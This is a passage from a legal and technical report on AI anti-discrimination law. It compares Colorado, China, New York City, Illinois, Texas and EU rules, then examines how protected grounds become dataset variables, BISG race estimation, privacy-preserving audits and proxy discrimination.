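Colorado expected to replace its 2024 act, so it joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause, which a magistrate judge granted on 27 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Governor Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, and the 2024 act never took effect.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* has no list of grounds and no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, the bill also omits the earlier act's mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments. It mostly provides a right to information, which applies when a system materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, home, loan, insurance, healthcare or public benefits. If the decision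 goes against her, the company has 30 days to describe it in plain language and explain what the system contributed. She can ask what kinds of personal data the system used and where they came from. She can also correct factual errors, though she can't demand a correction of the score itself, and request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

These rights could help a claimant discover, for example, that a model used her postcode, but they will not show her how applicants of other ethnic groups fared, which she would need to know for a disparate impact claim.

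On discrimination, the new act refers to existing state law, including the Anti-Discrimination Act, so limited English and reproductive health are no longer named. Someone treated worse on either ground would have to argue that this was discrimination by national origin or sex. But the act strengthens claimants' position in one respect, because the developer of a system may be liable under those laws as well as the company using it, and the act requires courts to divide fault between them. Neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination, though a developer is not liable if its customer used the system in a way the developer never intended or marketed.

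Colorado still has a list written for algorithms in its insurance law. A 2021 statute forbids insurers to use external consumer data, algorithms or predictive models that unfairly discriminate by race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. The list omits age, presumably because insurers routinely price by it. The 2026 act treats insurers covered by this statute as already compliant in their insurance business.

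The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules by then. He published a draft on 11 August 2026 and a revised one on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, describes detailed proposals on when a system "materially influences" a decision, what companies must disclose and what counts as meaningful human review. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations wanted stronger rules.

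Enforcement will start after the act takes effect. The April court order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described enforcement as still suspended in October. Once the rules are final, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction. The attorney general may not pursue any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request, so for a period the state will not be able to penalize companies for breaking the new act. The act gives individuals no new right to sue, but they can still bring claims under the Anti-Discrimination Act. Little seems to remain of the equal protection argument, because the duty and the exemption that the Justice Department attacked are both gone.

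### China's list for generative AI

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services that produce text, images and other content for the public. Article 4 requires "effective measures" against discrimination when companies design algorithms, select training data, build and improve models and provide the service. It names eight grounds: ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health. The list is semi-closed because the Chinese text ends it with a word meaning "and so on".

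Region and occupation are unusual entries on the Chinese list. Prejudice against people from particular provinces is common enough in China to have its own name, and some job advertisements have openly excluded them. The EU's equality directives would not cover a chatbot that describes people from Henan as thieves, unless a court treated being from Henan as an ethnic origin. The Chinese list omits disability, though health presumably covers part of it.

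The measures do not define discrimination or distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. They set out no claim for the person affected, so enforcement depends on regulators. In practice, the rule largely restricts content. In a 2024 technical document, Chinese standard-setters treat discriminatory content as a category of risk, with a subtype for each of the eight grounds, and expect providers to test their models for it. The measures do not cover a company that uses a conventional scoring model to reject job applicants over 35, because its model generates no content for the public.

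### New York City's choice of what to measure

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

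The law requires the auditor to assess disparate impact by sex and by race or ethnicity, the categories that large employers report to the federal government on the EEO-1 form. The city's human rights law protects more than twenty grounds at work, including age, disability, height and weight, which are not on the form. An auditor could therefore miss that a video-interview tool gives low scores to people who stutter. The employer might still be liable for disability discrimination, but a rejected candidate could not learn of the problem from the published summary.

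The choice is defensible for practical reasons. Many employers have data on race and sex because of the federal form, while applicants often keep disabilities to themselves. Disabilities also differ so much that one figure for all disabled people could hide a serious problem for deaf applicants. Leaving out age is harder to excuse, since an auditor could sort candidates into age bands fairly easily.

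For each category, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category

If a tool advances 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.7. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median. The city's rules also require ratios for combinations, such as Black women, but let the auditor leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. Because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue under other laws.

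For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers as a job-seeker would. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The other employers may still have complied, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider therefore cannot tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has no such tool. The paper's title refers to this problem.

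The state comptroller's audit of December 2025 also pointed to weak enforcement. The responsible city department had received two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. A system that relies on complaints was always likely to struggle, because applicants often do not know that an employer has used a tool on them.

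### Effects in Illinois, intent in Texas

The Illinois and Texas statutes, both in force since 1 January 2026, take their protected grounds from existing law. They differ on what a claimant or regulator has to show.

Illinois House Bill 3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act to bar employers from using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" on a protected ground in decisions such as recruitment, promotion or dismissal. Employers also may not "use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes", and they must tell workers when they use AI for such decisions. The Act's long list of protected grounds in employment includes marital status, family responsibilities, conviction record and reproductive health decisions. Victims can use the Act's ordinary complaints procedure and eventually go to court.

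The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act covers far more than employment, but it prohibits only developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". It defines a protected class by reference to state and federal civil rights laws and lists race, colour, national origin, sex, age, religion and disability as examples. A disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate". Only the attorney general can enforce the Act.

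An employer's model might learn to mark down applicants from mostly Black postcodes without anyone at the company intending it. In Illinois, that effect alone may be a violation. The state's rule on postcodes might also apply, though "as a proxy" could mean that the employer must have chosen postcodes as a substitute for race. The Texas AI act does not cover this employer unless the attorney general can prove intent, which is difficult when an algorithm produced the formula. A rejected applicant in Texas could still sue over disparate impact under Title VII, even though federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing such cases. The Texas act therefore adds little to existing law, except against someone who builds a discriminatory system on purpose.

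| Law | Grounds | Conduct covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Those in EU law | Failing to examine data for bias and mitigate it | Due to apply from December 2027 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Those in each party's domestic and international law | Governments must adopt or maintain equality measures | Open for ratification |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Twelve, plus others in state or federal law | Failing to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Repealed before it took effect |
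| Colorado SB 26-189 | None of its own; refers to state law | Failing to give notices, corrections or human review | Takes effect 1 January 2027; enforcement suspended |
| China's generative AI measures, Article 4 | Eight, semi-closed | Failing to prevent discrimination in public services | In force |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Sex, race or ethnicity | Using a hiring tool without an audit and notice | In force, weakly enforced |
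| Illinois HB 3773 | Those in the state's Human Rights Act | Discriminatory effects; postcodes as proxies; lack of notice | In force |
| Texas AI act | Those in state and federal civil rights law | Intentional discrimination | In force |

### Federal attempts to displace state rules

The lawsuit in Colorado is part of a wider federal campaign against state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order in which he singled out Colorado's 2024 act, claiming that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid differences between groups. He also used the order to set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to sue states, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states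 with laws the administration considers onerous.

An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that the statute is unconstitutional. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the order as a process for discouraging and challenging state laws and possibly pre-empting them later. In March 2026 the administration sent Congress a legislative framework, which Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) describes as part of the same campaign. According to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), a federal proposal in July specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. The state had repealed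 the ban two months earlier.

None of these efforts had displaced a state discrimination rule by December 2026. The pause in Colorado came closest, and the state agreed to it. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected Colorado's new act to take effect on 1 January, along with new California rules on automated decisions. The California rules generally let people opt out of such decisions or appeal to a human. They exempt tools that only assess applicants' ability for hiring or admissions, provided the tools work and do not unlawfully discriminate. California therefore also relies on grounds from existing law.

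A federal statute overriding only state and local AI laws would probably leave most protection against discrimination in place. The Illinois Human Rights Act and Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act apply to an employer's decisions whether or not the employer used a model. But workers in Illinois would lose the rule on postcodes and the right to be told about AI use, and employers in New York City could stop publishing audits.

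## Turning a legal category into a variable in a dataset

An auditor in New York City can calculate an impact ratio only if the employer's data contain columns for sex and race. Every statistical comparison of groups needs a variable that assigns each person to a group, and anti-discrimination law does not provide one. Courts ask why a decision went against a particular person, and they decide what "sex" or "disability" covers as cases arise. A dataset fixes the groups in advance and usually gives each person one value.

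### Sex

The word "sex" covers more in American employment law than in British law, even though the highest courts of both countries started from biological sex. Sex may therefore not be the easiest ground to record, although most forms already ask for it.

In *Bostock*, the 2020 case on gay and transgender employees, the US Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that "sex" meant only the biological distinction between male and female. It then asked whether the employer would have made the same decision if the employee's sex had been different. Suppose a company has two employees who are attracted to men, one a woman and the other a man, and fires only the man. His sex made the difference, so this is sex discrimination. The same reasoning protects an employee who was identified as male at birth and is fired for living as a woman. An employer that treats gay men and lesbians equally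 badly is still liable, because it discriminates against both.

A column with the values "male" and "female" can miss discrimination against gay applicants. Suppose a hiring model advances 40% of straight applicants and 10% of gay ones, and 5% of the applicants of each sex are gay. The selection rate is 38.5% for both men and women, so the impact ratio is 1, but the gay applicants may well have a claim for sex discrimination under *Bostock*.

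The UK Supreme Court's *For Women Scotland Ltd (Appellant) v The Scottish Ministers (Respondent)* (2025) concerned the meaning of "man", "woman" and "sex" in the Equality Act 2010. The case arose from a Scottish law on the number of women on public boards. The Scottish government counted trans women as women if they had a gender recognition certificate, a document that changes a person's legal sex for many purposes. According to a summary by barristers at Doughty Street Chambers, *Supreme Court rules on the definition of ‘sex’ under the Equality Act* (2025), the Court held that sex in the Act means sex at birth and that a certificate does not alter it.

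Trans people remain protected under the separate ground of gender reassignment. They can still claim sex discrimination too, as the law firm DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules that meaning of ‘man’ and ‘woman’ in Equality Act* points out. A trans woman could do so if an employer rejected her because it perceived her as a woman.

An auditor therefore needs data on sex, sexual orientation and transgender status to cover everything that "sex" includes in American employment law. Britain treats these as three separate grounds, and an employer's record of someone's sex may not match the legal ground, because a gender recognition certificate entitles its holder to a new birth certificate. Only about 8,500 people had a certificate at the time of the judgment, so the mismatch would barely change a large employer's selection rates, though it could decide an individual's claim. In EU law, the Court of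 Justice has treated dismissal for gender reassignment as sex discrimination since 1996, but sexual orientation is a separate ground.

### Race and ethnic origin

American federal agencies collect data on race under a standard from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 1997 version had one question on whether a person was Hispanic and another on race, with five categories. The race categories fitted many Hispanic people badly. Wang (2025) notes in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that 97% of people recorded as "some other race" in the 2000 census were Hispanic.

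In March 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) merged the separate questions on race and ethnicity into one with seven categories: American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black or African American, Hispanic or Latino, Middle Eastern or North African, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and White. People can choose more than one. The Middle Eastern or North African category is new. The 1997 standard counted people in that group as White.

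The courts had read the law more broadly than that classification. In 1987 the Supreme Court let a professor born in Iraq sue his college for race discrimination under a civil rights statute from 1866, because the statute covers discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics. If a model marked down applicants with Arabic names, data in the 1997 categories, which count people of Middle Eastern origin as white, would show only a slightly lower selection rate for white people.

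The future of the 2024 standard is uncertain. Agencies had until March 2029 to adopt it, and the Trump administration extended the deadline by six months. In December 2025 the government's chief statistician, Mark Calabria, said that OMB was reviewing the standard itself, which was still officially in force. Most existing datasets follow the older categories, so an analyst who merges them with newer files cannot tell which of the people recorded as white in the older files would now choose a different category.

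EU countries have no common set of ethnic categories, and several record country of birth instead of ethnicity. The Court of Justice considered the difference in *Jyske Finans* (2017). A Danish lender had asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia for extra identification because of his birthplace. The Court held that country of birth is only one of several factors that make up ethnic origin and cannot establish it alone. An auditor who compares borrowers by birthplace may find a real problem, but would need more evidence to connect it to the protected ground of ethnic origin.

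### Age and disability

Most employers know their workers' ages, so the difficulty is deciding where to divide the age groups. US federal employment law protects people aged 40 and over, and only against employers who favour younger people. In 2004 the Supreme Court rejected a claim by workers in their forties whose employer had kept a health benefit only for those who were at least 50. But comparing workers aged 40 and over with those under 40 is not enough, because the Court held in 1996 that a 56-year-old can bring a claim over losing his job to a 40-year-old.

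EU law has no such threshold. In *Kücükdeveci* (2010), the Court of Justice found that a German rule discriminated against younger workers by excluding employment before the age of 25 from the calculation of notice periods.

Researchers often choose age bands with neither rule in mind. Wang describes a popular discrimination test for language models that compares people over 60 with everyone younger, although American protection starts at 40. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) divided candidates on a large European job platform into three bands, under 27, 27 to 37 and over 37, based on the platform's age distribution. If recruiters there preferred 40-year-olds to 60-year-olds, the preference would not appear, because both ages are in the same band.

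Disability has no natural scale. The Americans with Disabilities Act defines it as a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity. The test depends on function, with no fixed list of conditions, and most benefits of treatment don't count. The Census Bureau's main annual survey covers six kinds of difficulty: hearing, seeing, thinking, walking, looking after oneself and going out alone. Someone who controls her diabetes with medication could truthfully answer no to all six, yet under federal regulations diabetes almost always qualifies as a disability.

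The EU definition of disability refers to participation in working life, so whether someone meets it may also depend on their job and workplace. A column can record a diagnosis or the person's own view, but neither determines whether the person is legally disabled.

### Perception and association

Even an accurate column describes only the person in that row, but a decision may be based on someone else's characteristic. Sharon Coleman was a legal secretary and the main carer for her disabled son. She alleged that her employer refused her the flexible hours it gave to parents of non-disabled children, and called her lazy when she asked for time off. In *Coleman* (2008), the Court of Justice held that the ban on direct disability discrimination could protect her even though she was not disabled.

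In September 2025 the Court extended this reasoning to indirect discrimination, in a case about an Italian station worker who needed fixed shifts to care for her disabled son. This extension matters more for predictive models than the earlier ruling. A scheduling model might learn to give fewer hours to staff who turn down early starts, and parents who do so to care for disabled children would lose income. If the employer's records contain only each worker's own disability, an audit would count these parents as non-disabled.

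A decision-maker can also be wrong about the person. Lisa Coffey, a police officer with some hearing loss, was doing her job without difficulty when she applied to transfer to the Norfolk force in England. The force rejected her because it feared that her hearing would get worse and she would end up on restricted duties. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2019 that this was discrimination based on perceived disability, whether or not she was disabled, so the law protected her even though she could have answered no to a disability question on a monitoring form.

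For claims like hers, the useful variable is what the decision-maker believed. Researchers get closer to measuring it by sending employers identical applications under names that suggest different groups. The technique works for only a few grounds. Wang recalls reviewers who asked for a name-based analysis of race to be repeated for disability, which names do not signal.

### Which grounds researchers study

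Research on fairness in machine learning concentrates on race and sex, largely because those are the columns researchers have. In 2022 Alessandro Fabris and colleagues surveyed the datasets in the field and found three especially popular. Adult lists the income, age, sex and race of people in a 1994 American survey. COMPAS covers criminal defendants in one Florida county, and researchers mostly use it to compare Black and white defendants. German Credit covers 1,000 loans from the 1970s.

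Many papers report results for men and women using the German Credit dataset, but its sex column is wrong. The original data combine sex and marital status in a single code. In 2019, the statistician Ulrike Grömping used the German documentation to show that one value covers both women who are or have been married and single men, so researchers cannot recover the sex of those borrowers from the file.

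Technical papers often represent the protected ground with a letter, *A*, which might stand for "race or gender", with *A* = 1 for the privileged group. Wang objects that this makes the grounds look interchangeable. A Black/white column leaves out about 11% of Americans, while a male/female column leaves out 1–2%, and the people left out of each need different handling. It may be informative to count a multiracial person under two races, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman contradicts the meaning of the term.

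Some of the resulting errors are obvious. Wang describes a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, that collected 16 stereotypes and applied each one to every group. One of its test sentences says that Asians should not work in science and engineering, which is close to the opposite of the usual stereotype. Rejecting that sentence does not show that a model is free of prejudice against Asian people.

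An analyst can also get the law wrong by reusing a pay-gap test designed for women to study Black workers. The US Equal Pay Act covers only sex and requires a comparison between substantially similar jobs. Title VII also covers race and does not require such similar jobs, so the reused test may exclude comparisons that the law would allow.

Techniques for correcting models do not always carry over from one ground to another either. Wang cites a comparison of 19 methods for handling differences between training data and real cases, which performed inconsistently across datasets and attributes. But not every ground needs its own mathematics. A general measure of pay gaps, for example, can draw attention to disabled workers, whom researchers often neglect. Wang asks only that researchers justify applying a method developed for one ground to another, which seems a modest demand.

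Legal lists also influence research directly. BBQ, a benchmark that Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, tests whether language models fall back on stereotypes when they answer questions. In one example, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a taxi by app, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't include enough information to tell, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined.

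BBQ has nine categories, taken largely from the grounds listed by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The federal employment statutes do not list two of these categories, physical appearance and socio-economic status, but they do list genetic information, which BBQ omits. Developers around the world have used the benchmark, so an American agency's list has affected how they test models for countries with other laws. A South Korean adaptation added four categories, including region of origin and educational background.

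### Legal limits on collecting the data

Data protection law may prevent an organisation from collecting the variable it needs. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special category data unless an exception applies. These data cover four of the six grounds in the equality directives: ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and disability, which comes under health. The other two, sex and age, are ordinary personal data. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, as a husband's name may reveal a man's sexual orientation. Guessing customers' ethnicity from their surnames would therefore probably need an exception too.

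Explicit consent is one exception, but it must be freely given. He and colleagues explain that employers can rarely rely on it, because job applicants may fear that refusing will count against them. Another exception covers a substantial public interest laid down in EU or national law. British law uses it to let organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality.

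The AI Act's exception for detecting and correcting bias is of this kind. Under Article 10(5), only providers of high-risk systems could rely on it, and only where strictly necessary. It would have begun to apply with the rest of Article 10. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a broader provision, Article 4a, with effect from 27 July 2026. Providers can therefore already use the exception, although their duty to look for bias begins only in December 2027.

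Article 4a also covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, and it extends to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. All of them must meet the same conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical limits restrict re-use of the data, with strong security such as pseudonymisation;
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it;
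- no other party receives or accesses the data;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed the data.

The European Commission's original proposal was looser. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the requirement that such processing be strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that the Council restored that standard in its negotiating position. The final text kept it.

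It is less clear whether the exception covers checks on a system already in use. He and colleagues read both the old Article 10(5) and the Commission's proposal as limited to training, validation and testing data. In the final text, the rule for providers of high-risk systems still refers to the duties about those datasets, while the rule for deployers does not and specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs. Under that wording, an employer may have more freedom to check its hiring model's decisions by ethnicity than the company that built the model.

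The conditions will also make some audits difficult. An employer that relies on Article 4a cannot simply send a file with applicants' ethnicity to an outside auditor, since no other party may have access. Because the employer must delete the data, it is harder to repeat an analysis later, for instance when a rejected applicant sues. Article 4a does not oblige deployers, or anyone outside the high-risk category, to look for bias.

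A separate reform of the GDPR is unlikely to solve these problems. The Commission has proposed an exception for special category data used in developing and operating AI. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, it would apply only where an organisation does not aim to process such data but some remain anyway, so it would not cover an auditor who collects ethnicity data to measure bias. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected the European Parliament to settle its position in February.

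American law has no general ban on collecting sensitive data, but Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The idea is that a lender cannot discriminate by a characteristic it does not know. Mortgages are the main exception, because federal law requires lenders to request and report data on race, ethnicity and sex. A narrow exception also covers lenders that run a formal test of their own compliance.

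In 2003 the Federal Reserve, which then wrote the rule, considered letting lenders collect data on applicants' race for loans other than mortgages, but it kept the ban. Researchers can therefore study racial gaps in mortgage lending from reported data, while those who study car loans or credit cards usually have to estimate each applicant's race.

### Estimating race from surname and address

The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two census tables, one showing the racial make-up of each common surname and the other showing where each racial group lives. For every person it calculates

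P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to the race. The second is the share of the country's members of that race who live in that area. The analyst multiplies the two terms for each race and scales the results so they add up to 1.

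Suppose an applicant's surname belongs to Black people in 40% of cases and to white people in 60%. Her area is home to 0.02% of all Black people in the country and 0.005% of all white people. The calculation is:

- Black: 0.40 × 0.0002 = 0.00008
- White: 0.60 × 0.00005 = 0.00003
- Estimated probability that she is Black: 0.00008 ÷ (0.00008 + 0.00003) = 8/11, or about 73%

An address can raise the estimated probability that a person is Black even if the area is not mostly Black. In a country with 40 million Black and 200 million white people, an address in an area with 8,000 Black and 10,000 white residents would raise the estimate, because the surname table already reflects the national mix and Black people are much more common in this area than in the country as a whole.

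The formula follows from Bayes' theorem and the assumption that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. The assumption is only roughly true. For example, Korean and Vietnamese surnames both suggest that a person is Asian, but Korean and Vietnamese Americans often live in different places.

In 2009, Marc Elliott and colleagues tested BISG on 1.9 million health plan members who had reported their race or ethnicity. The estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the reports. For a randomly chosen member and non-member of a group, the method gives the member the higher probability of belonging to it about 93% of the time. It did poorly for Native American and multiracial people.

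The method also identifies Black Americans especially poorly, because many share surnames with white Americans. About 23% of people called Smith and 48% of people called Williams are Black, while more than 90% of people called Garcia are Hispanic. In a 2014 study for a lenders' trade association, Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane applied BISG to mortgage data that included the borrowers' race. When they classified borrowers as Black only if the estimated probability was at least 80%, they identified fewer than a quarter of the Black borrowers. The trade association had an interest in a poor result. A lower threshold would have identified more Black borrowers, but it would also have misclassified more people who were not Black.

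These errors carry over into the estimated disparity. Suppose a lender has 500 Black and 500 white applicants and approves 60% of the first group and 80% of the second. The true gap is 20 percentage points. An estimate that puts a random fifth of each group in the wrong column gives these figures:

| | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated Black | 400 Black, 100 white | 240 + 80 | 64% |
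| Estimated white | 400 white, 100 Black | 320 + 60 | 76% |

The gap shrinks to 12 points, and the impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84. US agencies usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, which the lender would now avoid.

Errors that are not random can instead overstate the gap in approval rates. Suppose that 200 of the 500 Black applicants live in poor, mostly Black areas and have an approval rate of 45%, while the other 300 live in mixed areas and have a rate of 70%. A strict threshold might classify only the first 200 as Black and everyone else as white. The estimated rates would be 45% and about 76%, a gap of 31 points.

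Analysts can avoid thresholds by using the probabilities as weights, so that the applicant in the earlier example counts 73% towards the Black average and 27% towards the white one. This tends to understate the gap, because applicants with the same surname and area all get identical weights. If the lender refuses the Black applicants among them more often than the white ones, the estimate misses that difference. In 2019 Jiahao Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on mortgage data, using location alone to estimate race. Thresholds generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off, and weights tended to understate it.

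Better statistics can remove part of the error. Cory McCartan and colleagues developed a correction and tested it in North Carolina, where the voter file includes race. It reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. Their method relies on another assumption, that surname has no effect on the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded characteristics. That assumption could fail if a lender's staff or model treats applicants differently because of their surnames.

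Regulators have used BISG despite its faults. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department used it to argue that Ally, a car finance company, had charged minority borrowers more. Ally agreed to pay $80 million in compensation and an $18 million penalty. Colorado's insurance regulator has proposed that life insurers test their models using a version of BISG that also considers first names. The method is better suited to studying large groups than individuals, since an applicant with a 73% probability of being Black has a 27% chance of not being Black.

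### Measuring groups without seeing individual data

EU companies have no comparable surname tables, and they face the limits in Article 9. He and colleagues propose asking applicants directly without letting the employer see the answers. They use multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic techniques that lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without revealing that data to one another.

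In one design, an independent organisation, such as a research centre or a charity, asks candidates for their ethnicity or other characteristics after they learn the outcome of their application. Candidates can refuse. Their consent is more likely to count as freely given because the organisation asking is not the one that assessed them, and their response can no longer affect the decision.

Suppose a candidate's answer has the code 3. The organisation's software picks a random number, say 5,812, and splits the answer into two shares. It sends 3 + 5,812 = 5,815 to the employer and keeps −5,812. It then deletes the original answer and the random number. Neither share alone reveals anything about the answer, but the two add up to 3. The software also splits a dummy code of −1 for each candidate who refused to answer, so the employer cannot tell who answered.

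To calculate a selection rate, the two parties run a joint program on their shares. For each candidate, the program checks whether the hidden sum equals a given group's code and produces a 1 or a 0 that neither party can see. It multiplies this by the employer's record of whether the candidate succeeded, adds up the results and discloses only figures for the group. The employer's data stay with the employer, and the dummy codes are not counted.

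He and colleagues found that the program's results on synthetic data matched an ordinary calculation almost exactly. They then ran it on 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates on the job platform, which took about 46 minutes. This is good evidence that the computation can handle a large employer's data, but weaker evidence about the legal and social parts of the design. The test used only age and gender, which candidates had already given the platform and which Article 9 does not cover, and the platform simulated the independent organisation internally.

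In practice, the privacy guarantee would depend on the employer and the organisation following the protocol and not pooling their shares. The published figures can also reveal who belongs to a protected group. If an employer invites only one candidate to an interview and the results show that one Roma candidate got an interview, the employer knows that this candidate is Roma.

Some organisations already use the technique outside recruitment. The Boston Women's Workforce Council has employers submit encrypted pay data, from which it calculates wage gaps by sex and race without seeing any company's figures. In the hiring design, candidates decide whether to take part, and a small or skewed response can make the results unreliable. If 25 members of a group respond and 40% of them were successful, the usual 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way.

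A larger sample does not help if people's willingness to answer depends on the outcome. Suppose 100 deaf candidates apply and 40 succeed. If half of the rejected candidates answer afterwards, but only a quarter of the successful ones, the data will contain 30 rejections and 10 successes, and the measured success rate will be 25% instead of 40%. The statistical corrections that He and colleagues suggest for such gaps need assumptions about the people who did not answer, and the encryption hides who they are.

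## Whether a model may use a protected characteristic or a stand-in for it

The design by He and colleagues keeps candidates' ethnicity out of the employer's files, but the employer's model can still treat candidates differently because of ethnicity if other features reveal it. Whether that is direct discrimination depends on the legal system. European courts ask why someone was treated worse, while American courts look for an intention to treat a group differently.

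### Reasons in Europe, intentions in the United States

Mr and Mrs James were both 61 when they went swimming at a council pool in Eastleigh, England. She got in free and he had to pay, because the council gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three votes to two that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council only wanted to help pensioners. XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, a case report for employers, explains that the council's intention and motive were irrelevant. The judges asked only whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex.

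EU law also disregards motive, and a Finnish tribunal applied this to a credit-scoring model in 2018. A lender had refused to finance a man's online purchase of building materials. Its model awarded points for sex and first language, among other things, and he would have passed if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The lender relied on statistics about how often each group failed to pay. The tribunal found direct discrimination and ordered the lender to stop the practice or pay €100,000.

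Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, point out that British law has no general ban on knowing or considering a protected characteristic, only on treating someone worse because of it. They suggest that a developer may be able to include one in a model if it improves accuracy and nobody is treated worse as a result. An occupational health model that compares a worker's haemoglobin level with the normal range for their sex might qualify. There is no British guidance on this, so a developer who tries it takes a risk.

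Disparate treatment in the United States requires intent, but not hostility. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles pension scheme that required larger contributions from women because women live longer on average. The statistics were accurate, but openly setting contributions by sex was enough to violate Title VII.

If a decision-maker does not openly use a protected characteristic, the claimant has to prove that the decision-maker intended to target the group. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) gives the example of redlining. When the law stopped American banks and insurers from considering race, many refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods. This was disparate treatment because they chose the neighbourhoods for their racial make-up.

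In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court distinguished between a factor that is merely correlated with age and one used as a stand-in for it. Walter Biggins was 62 when his employer fired him, a few weeks before he qualified for a pension. The Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension is not in itself age discrimination, because the pension depended on years of service. The case would have been different if the company had targeted employees close to a pension because it assumed they were likely to be older.

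*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) reports that most scholars have assumed a developer can avoid disparate treatment by leaving the protected characteristic out of the model's inputs, unless someone chose the other features to harm a group.

### How much algorithmic bias is direct discrimination

*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2022) argues that many European scholars were wrong to expect direct discrimination to matter little for algorithms. European claimants do not have to prove intention, so more biased models may be directly discriminatory than American writing suggests.

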